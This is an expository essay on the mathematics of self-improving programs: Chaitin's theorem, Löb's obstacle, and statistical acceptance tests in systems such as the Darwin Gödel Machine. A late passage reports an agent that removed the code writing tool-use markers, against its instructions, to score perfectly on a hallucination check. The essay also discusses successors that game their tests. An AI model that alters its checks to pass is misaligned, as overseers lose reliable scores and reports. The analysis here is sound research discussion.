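Chaitin's limit obstructs self-improvement only if better programs are more complex than the ones they replace. A program that replaces linear search with binary search need not be more complex, but it only returns the same answers faster. A successor that predicts better than its parent, or proves theorems its parent can't, seems to need added complexity.

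### Two arguments that it does

Anton Troynikov argued on Twitter that recursive self-improvement is impossible. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* reproduces most of his thread. He defines intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions about the world from the available information. He argues that a program that predicts more of the world, and does so more accurately, captures more of the world's complexity and so must be more complex itself. To improve itself, a program would therefore have to output a program more complex than itself, which he calls a contradiction.

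The last step is correct for a closed parent, up to a small constant. The step before it is doubtful. Troynikov supports it by arguing that if a shorter program predicted the world as well as $p$ does, $K(p)$ would not be the shortest possible length.

Chaitin's heuristic principle is a similar claim about axioms. In *Gödel's Theorem and Information* (1982), he writes that a twenty-pound theorem cannot be derived from ten pounds of axioms, where weight stands for complexity. If he is right, a successor that proves more than its parent needs more complex axioms.

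### Equally accurate predictors of different lengths

Troynikov's supporting argument mixes up two minimums. $K(p)$ is a minimum over the programs that make exactly the same predictions as $p$, mistakes included. A program that makes different mistakes, or fewer, can be much shorter.

A reader of the post gives the example of a ball thrown on the Moon. One program stores a hundred measured points on the ball's path and joins them with straight lines. With 32 bits each for time, distance and height, the points take 9,600 bits, and measurement errors in the last digits make them hard to compress. Another program stores the starting position, the starting velocity and the strength of gravity, which are five numbers or 160 bits, and calculates a parabola. The second program is both simpler and more accurate, because the ball's path curves between the measured points.

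Some readers proposed a more charitable interpretation, in which the parent is the shortest program that reaches a certain accuracy. A more accurate successor also reaches that accuracy, so it can't be shorter than the parent. This is true, but a program that people write will almost certainly contain a lot of unnecessary code, and so may its first thousand successors.

The thread is partly right, because some facts can only be learned by observation. If a coin lands in another room, the parent can't deduce which way it fell, and designing a cleverer successor won't help. But the successor doesn't have to contain such facts when the parent writes it. A program that runs any other program it receives as data has a small, fixed complexity, and with the right data it can do anything a program can do.

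### Deciding which programs halt

In his 2008 essay *Complexity and Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky responds to an older version of the argument, which holds that a closed program can't improve because its complexity can't grow. He grants that deciding halting for all programs of up to $n$ bits requires a complexity of about $n$, as membership in Legg's $P_n$ does. But, as he points out, it is a non sequitur to conclude that making a program more complex lets it decide more cases. Adding random bits to a program, for example, raises its complexity without helping it decide halting.

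Actual programs fall far short of this upper bound. Yudkowsky writes that he would "drop dead of shock" if a Turing machine with 500 states could decide halting for all machines with up to 50 states. So far, people have settled the halting question for every machine with up to five states, which took a great deal of effort. A parent of modest complexity could therefore have successors that are no more complex than it is but decide vastly more cases.

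His other example is a 400-bit program that simulates an entire universe, in which life evolves and civilisations build up science over trillions of years. Everything those civilisations discover has a complexity of at most about 400 bits, since the program produces all of it. A particular human brain is far more complex, because it takes much more information to describe, but nobody would expect it to be better at mathematics than those civilisations. The example assumes that such short laws of physics exist and that someone has a computer to run them on. It shows only that the definition of $K$ allows a successor to be both simple and powerful, not that this is possible in practice.

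### Chess endgame tables

Chess provides a real example. In 2012 a group at Moscow State University finished a set of tables covering chess positions with up to seven pieces, including kings. For each position, the tables give the result with perfect play and the number of moves to checkmate, which is more than 500 in some positions. They take up about 140 terabytes.

A simple program can generate such tables. It first marks the positions in which the player to move is checkmated. It then marks a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. It repeats this second step until nothing changes, and the positions still unmarked are draws.

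A program like this takes a few thousand lines of code. If it compresses to 100 kilobytes, the complexity of the tables is at most about 800,000 bits, although the tables are more than a billion times as long. A parent that contains the generator but no tables can play these endings perfectly by recomputing all the results before every move. Its successor stores the tables and looks up the answer. Both programs compute the same function, so the function's complexity doesn't change, and the successor's text is only slightly more complex than the parent's because the parent can print it.

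But the parent needs months on a supercomputer for each move, and the successor needs a fraction of a second. Anyone playing against them would call the successor stronger. The parent can also certify the successor, using induction on the number of moves to checkmate to prove the generator correct. The proof needs no statement about complexity.

### Stronger axioms

Storing results only saves time, since the parent could have computed them itself. A successor with stronger axioms can do something its parent can't do in any amount of time.

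The simplest way to strengthen a consistent system $F$ is to add the axiom "$F$ is consistent". By Gödel's second theorem, $F$ doesn't prove this. The new system, $F_1$, also proves things that are useful to a program, for example, that the awkward binary search, which first looks through the proofs of $F$ for a contradiction, is correct for every list.

The new axiom is also very cheap. A program that lists the theorems of $F$ can construct the sentence "$F$ is consistent" from its own code, so the complexity increases only by the fixed instructions for doing this. The step repeats. $F_2$ adds the axiom that $F_1$ is consistent, $F_3$ adds the same for $F_2$, and

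$$K(F_n) \le K(F) + 2\log_2 n + c.$$

As a made-up example, suppose the program for $F$ takes 20,000 bits and the extra instructions take 500. After a million steps the system takes about 20,540 bits. Each system in the series proves a statement that the previous one can't, and all of them are sound if $F$ is. A closed parent can write down any of them. So Chaitin's weights give the wrong result, because the power to prove theorems increases at each of the million steps while the weight increases by less than three per cent in total.

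Turing studied these series in his doctoral thesis, published in 1939. One can combine all the systems $F_1, F_2, F_3, \dots$ into a single system, add the axiom that the combined system is consistent, and continue the series from there. Turing showed that for every program $R$ that never halts, one such extra step is enough to prove that $R$ never halts, if one writes the series in a suitable way. In 1962 Solomon Feferman showed that a much longer series, with a stronger axiom in place of consistency, can prove every true statement of arithmetic.

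The difficulty is in finding "a suitable way" to build the series. In Turing's series, the $n$th entry is the ordinary $F_n$ as long as $R$ is still running after $n$ steps. If $R$ ever halts, the series continues instead with a system that has its own consistency as an axiom, which makes it inconsistent. The axiom "the combined system is consistent" therefore implies that $R$ never halts. But if $R$ does halt, the axiom is false, so adopting it without knowing whether $R$ halts is a gamble. The information about whether $R$ halts comes from the choice of series, and a parent has no general method for making that choice.

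### Whether the limit measures strength

A more complex system also need not be able to prove more. In *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (1998), Raatikainen set out to refute the idea that a system's complexity limit reflects its strength. Van Lambalgen had objected to this idea in 1989, but Raatikainen thought readers had not found the objection conclusive.

He measures a program by its number in a list of all programs, and shows that reordering the list can give the limit any value. To make it 0 for set theory, he gives the number 0 to a program that searches for a set-theory proof that some object has complexity above 0, then prints that object. If the search succeeded, the printed object would have complexity 0, so set theory can't prove that any object has complexity above 0. Neither can any weaker sound system, so Robinson arithmetic and set theory have the same limit.

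To make the limit enormous, he gives the number 1 to a program that prints the system's axioms and fills the next places, as many as he likes, with machines that do nothing. The system easily proves that these machines print nothing, so it proves that a particular object has a huge complexity, although its own axioms have complexity 1. (Chaitin's bound of $N + c$ survives, because $c$ depends on the list and is huge here too.)

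Raatikainen admits that these lists are bizarre, but argues that no list is the natural one. The usual reply comes from Kolmogorov. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) quotes Kolmogorov's 1965 prediction that reasonable choices would agree to within hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, so that the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* is practically unique. A difference of hundreds of bits matters little for a long novel, but it matters more for the limits of formal systems, which may all be small. Van Lambalgen complained that nobody knew whether set theory has a higher limit than Peano arithmetic, and Raatikainen answers that the question has no meaning until someone fixes a coding.

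His case also rests on examples other than strange lists. Adding a million pointless definitions to a system makes its axioms more complex but proves nothing new about numbers, so the limit doesn't change. Primitive recursive arithmetic seems to need more complex axioms than set theory, even though set theory is far stronger.

He also says the limit is determined exactly by the first program in the list that runs forever without the system being able to prove that it does. This isn't quite right, because the system may still be able to prove what such a program would print if it halted. For example, if the program searches $F$ for a contradiction and prints 0 when it finds one, $F$ can rule out every other output. The first unsettled program only guarantees that the limit is at least about that high.

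Raatikainen uses his account of the limit's source to construct a version of Robinson arithmetic with a higher limit than second-order arithmetic, which is strong enough for nearly all ordinary mathematics. Another example, which doesn't rely on his account, adds a single axiom to Robinson arithmetic, the true statement that one particular million-bit string of coin flips has complexity above 999,000 bits. If the estimate of two kilobytes for set theory is roughly right, this system's limit is about sixty times as high as set theory's, but it can prove hardly any mathematics.

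### Defences of Chaitin's reading

In 1992 Chaitin narrowed his principle to cover only theorems that assert the complexity of a specific object. *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* quotes this version and observes that it is simply his incompleteness theorem.

Calude and Jürgensen, in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, tried to save the broader principle by redefining a sentence's weight as its complexity minus its length. The sentence $1 + n = n + 1$ becomes more complex as $n$ grows, but not heavier by this measure, because it also becomes longer. They show that a suitable sound system cannot prove any sentence heavier than some constant.

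Putting "if 0 = 1, then" in front of any sentence turns it into a theorem and changes its weight by at most a small constant. If there were arbitrarily heavy sentences, there would therefore be arbitrarily heavy theorems too. *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* treats this as a refutation, but the result seems more likely to be true but empty. In ordinary notation, some combinations of symbols, such as two equals signs in a row, never occur in a sentence. Every long sentence is therefore slightly compressible, and the weights of all sentences stay below a constant, whether or not they have proofs.

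The same article shows that no whole-number weight can work well. A contradiction proves every sentence, and every theory proves 0 = 0. If no theory could prove a sentence heavier than itself, every weight would lie between the weight of 0 = 0 and the weight of a contradiction. The infinite series $F_1, F_2, F_3, \dots$ would then have to share finitely many values.

Porter's *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) suggests a more modest reading, that if we define randomness as strictly as Kolmogorov complexity does, we can no longer certify that strings are random. This fits the case of the parent program that flips coins.

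### Learning axioms from data

If a successor needs extra axioms, an open parent might be able to learn them. A sketch posted on an online forum uses Chaitin's weights as a measure of information and describes a ten-kilogram program that learns ten kilograms of facts about the world. The program then has twenty kilograms in total, so it can prove things about a twelve-kilogram successor. It hands over its data and shuts down, and the successor learns faster because it has a stronger mathematical theory.

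To raise the complexity limit in a useful way, new data would have to contain something like Chaitin's number $h$, the exact count of programs up to a given length that halt. Running programs gives a lower bound on $h$ that rises whenever another one halts, but it doesn't show that the rest will never halt. In a universe that a computer could simulate, no source of data can eventually confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it never halts. If one could, a computer could decide whether any program halts by running it while simulating the source, until either the program halted or the confirmation came. Turing proved that no computer can decide this for every program.

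Yudkowsky's essay makes the same point with a light in the sky that flashes the answers to halting problems. An observer with no other way to decide these problems has no reason to believe the flashes. To gain from them, the observer would have to have been built to trust the light, and the light would have to happen to be right.

The sketch's answer is that a learner doesn't need certainty. If nobody has found a contradiction in a system after long use, it's probably consistent, and this is a large part of why mathematicians trust set theory. That seems reasonable for consistency. A long run without halting is weaker evidence that a program never halts, since some programs run for a very long time before they halt. In either case the result is a probability, which a parent that changes itself only on proof can't use.

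Another reader objected that the upgrade is pointless. Suppose the parent's system $F$ proves that the successor's system $G$ proves only true statements. Whenever $G$ proves a statement, $F$ can check that proof and conclude that the statement is true. So $F$ already proves everything that $G$ does, and the parent gains no theorems by switching, although it may gain speed.

### Löb's theorem

The problem is worse than that objection suggests, because a parent can't establish this kind of trust even in a successor that uses the parent's own axioms. A footnote in *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* recommends this as the more interesting question and cites Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013).

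Suppose the successor will follow the same rule as the parent and act only when it has a proof, in its own system $G$, that the act is good. The parent can't check those proofs beforehand, because the successor hasn't found them yet. The natural argument is a general one. The successor will do $b$ only if $G$ proves that $b$ is good, and whatever $G$ proves is true, so $b$ will be good. The parent needs to prove the middle part, in the form

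$$\text{if } G \text{ proves } A, \text{ then } A,$$

where $A$ is the statement that $b$ is good.

The first case is $G = F$. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if $F$ proves "if $F$ proves $A$, then $A$", then $F$ already proves $A$. This follows from Gödel's second theorem. If we add "not $A$" to the axioms of $F$, the enlarged system can prove that $F$ doesn't prove $A$, since otherwise $A$ would be true. But if $F$ doesn't prove $A$, adding "not $A$" causes no contradiction. So the enlarged system has proved its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent, which can only happen if $F$ proves $A$.

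If the parent could prove the required statement for every possible act, $F$ would prove that every act is good, including deleting the route planner. The same happens when $G$ is stronger than $F$, because $F$ can prove that $G$ proves everything $F$ does, so trusting $G$ would include trusting $F$.

A parent program can trust a successor that reasons in a weaker system. For example, if the induction axiom of Peano arithmetic is restricted to sufficiently simple statements, full Peano arithmetic can prove that the resulting system's simple theorems are true. But a series of successors built this way loses strength at every step.

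This obstacle doesn't depend on complexity. In the made-up example, $F_1$ takes 500 more bits to describe than $F$, and the parent can't certify that $F_1$'s theorems are true. It can't certify the theorems of a successor with the same axioms and half the code either. Binary search doesn't raise this problem because it never acts on proofs of its own.

### A way round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss several ways round this. One, which they call parametric polymorphism, introduces a symbol $\kappa$ for a whole number whose value the axioms don't specify. In outline, the system $T$ consists of Peano arithmetic and an extra axiom for every statement $\varphi$ about a number:

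$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } \varphi(\kappa) \text{ and } \kappa > 0, \text{ then } \varphi(\kappa - 1).$$

So $T$ can infer that its own theorems are true, but only with $\kappa$ reduced by one. This small loss is enough to avoid Löb's theorem. If $\kappa$ is 0, the extra axioms are vacuously true. If they are true when $\kappa$ is 6, then so are the theorems of $T$, which is what the axioms state when $\kappa$ is 7. By induction they are true for every value of $\kappa$.

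Now suppose the parent's standard is that nothing goes wrong in the next $\kappa$ steps, and it considers a successor that will act only if $T$ proves that nothing goes wrong in the $\kappa$ steps after the switch. The parent shows directly that the one-step switch is harmless, and the extra axiom implies that nothing goes wrong in the $\kappa - 1$ steps after it. Together these make $\kappa$ steps, which meets the parent's standard. If $\kappa$ is 0, there is nothing to prove. The successor can use the same argument for its own successor, and so on, without any loss of strength.

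Since the theorems of $T$ are true for every value of $\kappa$, nothing ever goes wrong, although $T$ generally can't prove this. The method works for goals that can be stated step by step like this, and for successors that reason in $T$. It doesn't let the parent certify a move to a stronger system.

### Gödel's second theorem from Chaitin's

Löb's theorem is connected to complexity after all. The proof above relies on Gödel's second theorem, which Shira Kritchman and Ran Raz derived from Chaitin's theorem in 2010.

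They modelled their proof on a puzzle about a surprise examination. A teacher tells her students that they will have an exam one day next week, and that on the evening before it they won't know it is coming. The students reason that it can't be on Friday, because by Thursday evening they would know. With Friday ruled out, the same reasoning excludes Thursday, and then every other day.

Let $L$ be large enough for Chaitin's theorem to apply, so that a consistent $F$ proves no string or number to have complexity above $L$. Let $m$ be how many of the numbers from 0 to $2^{L+1} - 1$ have complexity above $L$. There are $2^{L+1}$ of these numbers but only $2^{L+1} - 1$ programs of at most $L$ bits, so $F$ proves that $m$ is at least 1.

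Now suppose that $F$ proves its own consistency. $F$ can also prove that if $m$ were exactly 1, all the other numbers would have short programs. $F$ could find these by running them, and could then prove that the one remaining number has complexity above $L$. By Chaitin's theorem $F$ would then be inconsistent, but $F$ has proved that it isn't, so $m$ is at least 2. The same argument shows that $m$ is at least 3, then 4, and eventually larger than the whole collection, which is a contradiction. So a consistent $F$ can't prove its own consistency. According to Kritchman and Raz, the students' reasoning also fails, because it assumes that the students can prove their own beliefs consistent.

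The mathematician Edward Nelson believed that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent and hoped to use this proof to show it. In 2011 he announced a proof of the inconsistency, but he withdrew it after Terence Tao and Daniel Tausk independently found an error. The introduction to his unfinished book *Elements* (Nelson, 2015) describes his later plan to complete a new proof with the help of Kritchman and Raz's argument. If he had succeeded, a parent that reasons in Peano arithmetic could certify any claim about its successor, because every statement can be proved in an inconsistent theory.

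A computer has now checked a version of the argument. Coquand (2026), in *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem*, had the language model Claude write the entire proof in Agda, a proof assistant. The proof concerns Basic Recursive Arithmetic, which is much weaker than Peano arithmetic and has no symbols for "for all" or "there exists". Claude got stuck proving inside this system that a simulated program finishes within a definite number of steps, but succeeded after Coquand suggested a known method for bounding that number.

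Coquand's version starts from the fact that the numbers from 0 to $N$ can't all have short programs, and removes one number at a time instead of counting the complex ones. If the numbers from 1 to $N$ all had short programs, the system could prove that 0 has none, which Chaitin's theorem forbids. So the numbers from 1 to $N$ can't all have short programs either, and the argument continues until only $N$ is left. Coquand compares this to the old puzzle about a heap of sand that seems to remain a heap whenever someone removes a grain. The proof is an Agda function that turns any proof of the system's own consistency into a proof that 0 = 1.

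## Does a self-improving program need proof at all?

Chaitin's theorem limits what a parent can prove, but there can be good evidence for a claim the parent can't prove. After ten thousand coin flips, its text has almost certainly become more complex, although no proof exists. Most programmers rely on evidence too. They test the new version and adopt it if it does better, and several recent self-modifying systems do the same.

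### What a finished test proves

Suppose the parent and its successor attempt the same 10,000 tasks, and the parent solves 7,000 while the successor solves 7,300. Both runs are finished calculations, so even Robinson arithmetic can prove the two totals. The proof covers only those 10,000 tasks. A successor containing a table of the answers would score 100% but might fail at everything else.

To conclude that the successor is better on new tasks, the parent needs a statistical argument, which assumes that the test tasks are independent random draws from the same source as the future ones. Each program's test score then estimates its true success rate, the share of all tasks from that source that it would solve.

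Testing a program on sampled tasks supports a weaker claim than the ones Chaitin's and Legg's theorems make unprovable. A predictor in Legg's $P_n$ has to learn every sequence up to a given complexity, and a sample can't show that. If a program solves all of 10,000 sampled tasks, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 tasks from the same source, but the sample doesn't show which tasks those are.

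### A gain of three points

For each task, let $D_i$ be 1 if only the successor solves it, −1 if only the parent does, and 0 otherwise. The average of the $D_i$ in the example is 0.03. Hoeffding's inequality, published in 1963, limits how far the average of many independent quantities is likely to stray from its true value. If the successor is really no better than the parent, the chance that the average over $n$ tasks reaches $t$ is at most

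$$e^{-nt^2/2}.$$

With $n = 10{,}000$ and $t = 0.03$, this is $e^{-4.5}$, or about 1.1%.

The inequality is conservative because it uses only the fact that each $D_i$ lies between −1 and 1. A sharper test uses only the tasks that exactly one program solved. There are at most 5,700 of these, 3,000 that only the successor solved and 2,700 that only the parent solved. If the programs were equally good, each of these tasks would be like a fair coin toss, and the chance of 3,000 or more heads in 5,700 tosses is less than 1 in 20,000.

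Neither figure is the probability that the successor is no better. If only one draft in a thousand is an improvement, a test with a 1% error rate could let through about ten useless drafts for each good one.

### Fifty rewrites

Suppose the parent tests one draft per rewrite, with a 1% chance each time of accepting a draft that is no better. The chance of at least one false acceptance is at most the sum of the separate chances, so the bound reaches 50% after 50 rewrites. If the tests are independent, the chance after 50 is at most about 39%. After 100 rewrites the bound reaches 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Rejected drafts count too, because each test could have led to a false acceptance. A parent that tries 20 drafts for every one it adopts passes the 50% bound before its third rewrite.

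The parent can limit the total chance of error by making each test stricter than the last. If it allows the $k$th test a $\delta/(k(k+1))$ chance of error, the total never exceeds $\delta$, because $1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + \dots$ adds up to 1.

A much stricter test takes only a few times as many tasks. By Hoeffding's inequality, establishing a three-point gain at the 1% level takes about 10,200 tasks. Running a million tests with a total risk of 1% requires a level of one in 100 million for each, which takes about 41,000 tasks per test. Smaller gains take far more tasks, about nine million for a tenth of a point even at the 1% level. The parent also needs new tasks for every test. If it reuses them, its drafts come to reflect what worked on those tasks before, and the tasks are no longer a fair sample.

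### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dropped Schmidhuber's requirement of proof because they considered it impossible to meet in practice. They give the example of giving a program an extra tool for running tests. The tool sounds helpful but may confuse the language model in a setup it wasn't designed for.

Their system starts with one coding agent, a language model with code that lets it run commands and edit files. The language model never changes. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent reads the logs of its test attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system tests the resulting new agent on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if it passes, and on 200 in total if it is among the best.

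A new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. The line of agents leading to the best one included two drops in score. A Gödel machine could in principle accept a temporary loss too, since its utility counts later gains, but it would first have to prove that those gains would outweigh the loss.

The first agent solved 20% of the sampled tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of changes to existing Python projects. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Versions without the archive, or in which the first agent made all the changes, did worse.

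These gains may not measure general coding ability. Zhang and colleagues note that SWE-bench tasks are probably in the training data of language models. Both agents use the same model, so memorised solutions can't explain the whole difference, though a better agent may be better at getting the model to produce them. The agents also read logs from the same tasks that determine their scores, so the tasks aren't a fresh sample.

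The transfer tests are better evidence. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score, although it had never trained on those tasks. The reverse test is much weaker evidence, because the score rose only from 20.0% to 24.5%. If that test used 200 tasks, the difference is nine tasks, which could easily be luck.

The design also assumes that an agent that codes better is better at improving itself. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which instead scores an agent by the performance of all its descendants. Its designers prove that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system has to estimate the value from the descendants already tested. *Hyperagents* (2026) removes the assumption about coding ability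 in another way, by letting agents edit the procedure that generates their improvements.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine gives no guarantee about its errors. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *SGM*, propose a Statistical Gödel Machine that does, by putting a statistical test where Schmidhuber has a proof. One of its rules accepts a draft only if the average measured gain is greater than

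$$(b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where each measured difference lies between $a$ and $b$, and $\delta$ is the error chance allowed for that test. This is Hoeffding's inequality rearranged. At the 1% level, the example needs a gain of 3.03 points, so the successor with 3 points narrowly fails.

Under another rule, the parent starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets a fifth of what it has on the successor at each task. The money is multiplied by 1.2 if only the successor solves the task and by 0.8 if only the parent does. When the successor is no better, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 units is at most 1%. The parent can therefore check after every task, then stop testing and accept the successor as soon as the money reaches 100. If the programs disagree on one task in ten and the successor wins 65% of the disagreements, this takes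 about 1,200 tasks.

The first version of the paper lets this money carry over from one draft to the next, so strong evidence for one draft can help a bad one pass. It also reports a gain of 5.51 percentage points from changing two training settings of an image classifier, measured over 30 training runs. The revised version states that this figure comes from a different baseline comparison and that the matched gain is 1.54 points. A careful acceptance rule can't correct such an error, because it relies on the comparison it is given. The revised version also no longer counts two other reported gains as certified.

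The revised version tests the method on a small problem where the true quality of every option is known. Adopting whatever looked better in a quick screening led to at least one false acceptance in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine had no false acceptances and a final score of 77.66%, compared with 75.82% for quick screening, but used about nine times as many evaluations. Testing each draft separately at a fixed 5% level, with no limit on the total risk, also produced no false acceptances. It used fewer evaluations than the Statistical Gödel Machine and ended with a slightly higher score.

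In simulations, the limit on total risk reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3–4% to 0.2% or less. Almost all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes that made no difference, and it also rejected more real improvements. For example, the fixed test, with at most 512 comparisons, has a 29% chance of accepting a draft that wins 55% of paired comparisons and loses 45%. Under the limit on total risk, that chance is below 5% by the tenth test.

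Wu and colleagues also prove that if each test's evidence has a fixed maximum strength and the total risk is limited, the expected number of acceptances is finite. Under these conditions, a parent program eventually stops improving unless it gathers more evidence as the tests become stricter.

The revised version includes only one complete training run, in which the system tried to improve itself twice. It trained an image classifier, then proposed continuing with a lower learning rate. In 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of images, the new classifier was right where the old one was wrong 3,941 times, and the reverse happened 954 times, so the system adopted the new one. The next proposal won 401 times and lost 405, and the system kept its current classifier.

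### Limiting the share of bad rewrites

Some 2026 systems limit the errors differently. *PACE* (2026) applies the betting rule to each draft separately, so errors can still add up over many drafts. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) instead limits the expected share of accepted rewrites that are bad. If the limit is 5%, a parent that makes 100 good rewrites can also accept a few bad ones, and its tests don't have to keep getting stricter.

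They compared their method with a rule that accepts any rewrite with a higher test score, using two language models and three benchmarks of question answering and programming. On average, 45.59% of the rewrites accepted by the simple rule were worse, compared with 2.78% for their method. Their guarantee accounts for reused test tasks by subtracting a correction from the evidence, but it assumes that the correction is large enough.

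Another difficulty is that the parent can influence the test. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) points out that a parent proposing its own changes may exploit weaknesses in the test, and that an adopted change can alter the tasks the program meets. The paper uses published statistical methods but doesn't prove that they remain safe when combined under these conditions.

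### What proof can do that tests can't

Testing can miss rare but disastrous failures. If a successor fails once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has a 99% chance of missing the failure. You would need about three million tasks without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. Ordinary tests on short lists would not have found the error in Java's binary search, but a proof that covered the computer's arithmetic would have.

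In an online discussion of self-modifying AI, one participant imagined a simulated human brain that makes billions of small changes to itself. He argued that ordinary careful reasoning couldn't give enough confidence in each change, and that formal proof was the only way he knew to get it. This seems too pessimistic for average performance. Keeping the total risk of error to 1% over a billion tests requires an error probability of one in $10^{11}$ per test, and by Hoeffding's inequality about 56,000 tasks are enough to establish a three-point gain at that level.

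His case is much stronger for disasters. If each of a billion versions might do irreversible damage before it is replaced, keeping the total risk to 1% requires that each version have at most a one in $10^{11}$ chance of doing so. Establishing this by testing, with 95% confidence, would take about 300 billion disaster-free runs of every version. Yampolskiy raises a related worry, that errors too slight to affect performance could accumulate over generations until the software breaks down or misjudges its successors.

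A successor can also do well on a test without being better. Zhang and colleagues used their system to try to stop a language model from claiming to have run tools that it hadn't. The code added markers to the log whenever a tool ran, and the scoring program treated these markers in the model's own text as a sign of invented output. One agent got a perfect score after two changes, but it had removed the code that wrote the markers, against its instructions, and the problem remained.

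Proof wouldn't have prevented this, because removing the markers is a provable improvement if the parent's goal is to maximise that score. Proof helps when a successor behaves well on the test tasks and badly elsewhere, because a proof about its code can cover every input.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* gives an extreme version of the same danger, in which every update raises the test score and lowers the true score. This can happen if each successor stores one more test answer and loses some ability on everything else. The paper shows that a randomised gate can't accept exactly the real improvements either, even if it may be wrong a third of the time. If one could, a computer could run it on every possible sequence of coin flips and take the majority verdict. That would give a gate without randomness that is always right, and no such gate exists. Statistical gates avoid this result because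 they only have to limit false acceptances and may reject real improvements.

### What tests can do that proof can't

Few useful changes to a large program come with a proof that they help. To prove that a coding agent will handle next year's bug reports better, the parent program would need axioms, which nobody has, about the reports people will write and how a language model with billions of weights responds to them. Chaitin's theorem isn't the cause, because the claim that the successor is better needn't imply high complexity. Yampolskiy cites Eric Nivel and Kristinn Thórisson, who argue that a program writing its own code has to work by experiment because proofs of correctness are intractable.

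A parent program that required proof could adopt only improvements like binary search and faster matrix multiplication, where people can state exactly what the program should do. These are valuable, but the Darwin Gödel Machine adopted no changes of this kind. Its changes included better ways to view and edit files, and making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

The parent can require proof for some properties and rely on tests for others. For example, it could require proof that a successor never deletes its backups, and use tests to find out whether the successor plans better routes. People already do this with compilers, whose correctness they can prove and whose speed they measure. In the same online discussion, another participant pointed out that the parent can choose changes that are easy to analyse. It can divide the situations the program might reach into a finite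 number of groups and list the transitions between them. The list must cover every possible transition but may include some that never happen. If no path through the list leads to a forbidden group, the program never reaches one.

This works for a successor whose behaviour the parent can describe now. The problem is harder when the successor will design its own successors, because the parent can't examine programs that don't exist yet, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle to trusting their proofs in general.

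### Probabilities for unproved statements

Tests provide evidence about what a program does, but a parent may also have to judge a mathematical statement that it hasn't proved. For example, the shortcut that always answers "yes" depends on Goldbach's conjecture. Ordinary probability theory helps little here because it gives probability 1 to every logical consequence of the axioms, even those nobody has proved.

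*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises these probabilities as it finds more proofs. It works like a market in which a share in a statement is worth one dollar if the statement is true, and the share's price is the statement's probability. The prices must be set so that, roughly, no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. If the prices ignored a simple pattern governing which statements are true, a trader could exploit the error, so the prices have to follow the pattern, often long before the algorithm finds the proofs.

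A market that paid out only on proof would give the probability that a statement is provable. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains how the algorithm avoids this. The algorithm values shares by considering which assignments of true and false to all statements are consistent with what it has proved so far. Unprovable statements can therefore have probabilities above zero, and the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1.

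By Chaitin's theorem, the parent can't prove "$K(w) > c$" for any string $w$, where $c$ is the parent's complexity limit. Probabilities that respect the counting argument still give a sensible result, because they must assign this statement more than 99.9999% on average over all strings of $c + 21$ bits.

We can't infer anything about a particular string from the average. If a string has a short program, the algorithm eventually finds that program, and the probability it assigns to "$K(w) > c$" falls to zero. If the string has no short program, no proof ever settles the question, and the probability approaches some value below 1 that depends partly on how the algorithm was set up. The same happens with the statement that $Q$ never halts, if it is true but the parent's axioms can't prove it. Two versions of the algorithm that both meet the market requirement could converge to different probabilities,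 and no later proof would show which was closer to the truth.

In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues claim only that their requirement captures "a portion" of good reasoning about logical facts. The known algorithm that meets it is far too slow to use, and its main guarantees concern the long run. A parent program that switches to a successor whenever the probability of an improvement exceeds 99% would still need some other reason to trust that figure when it switches.
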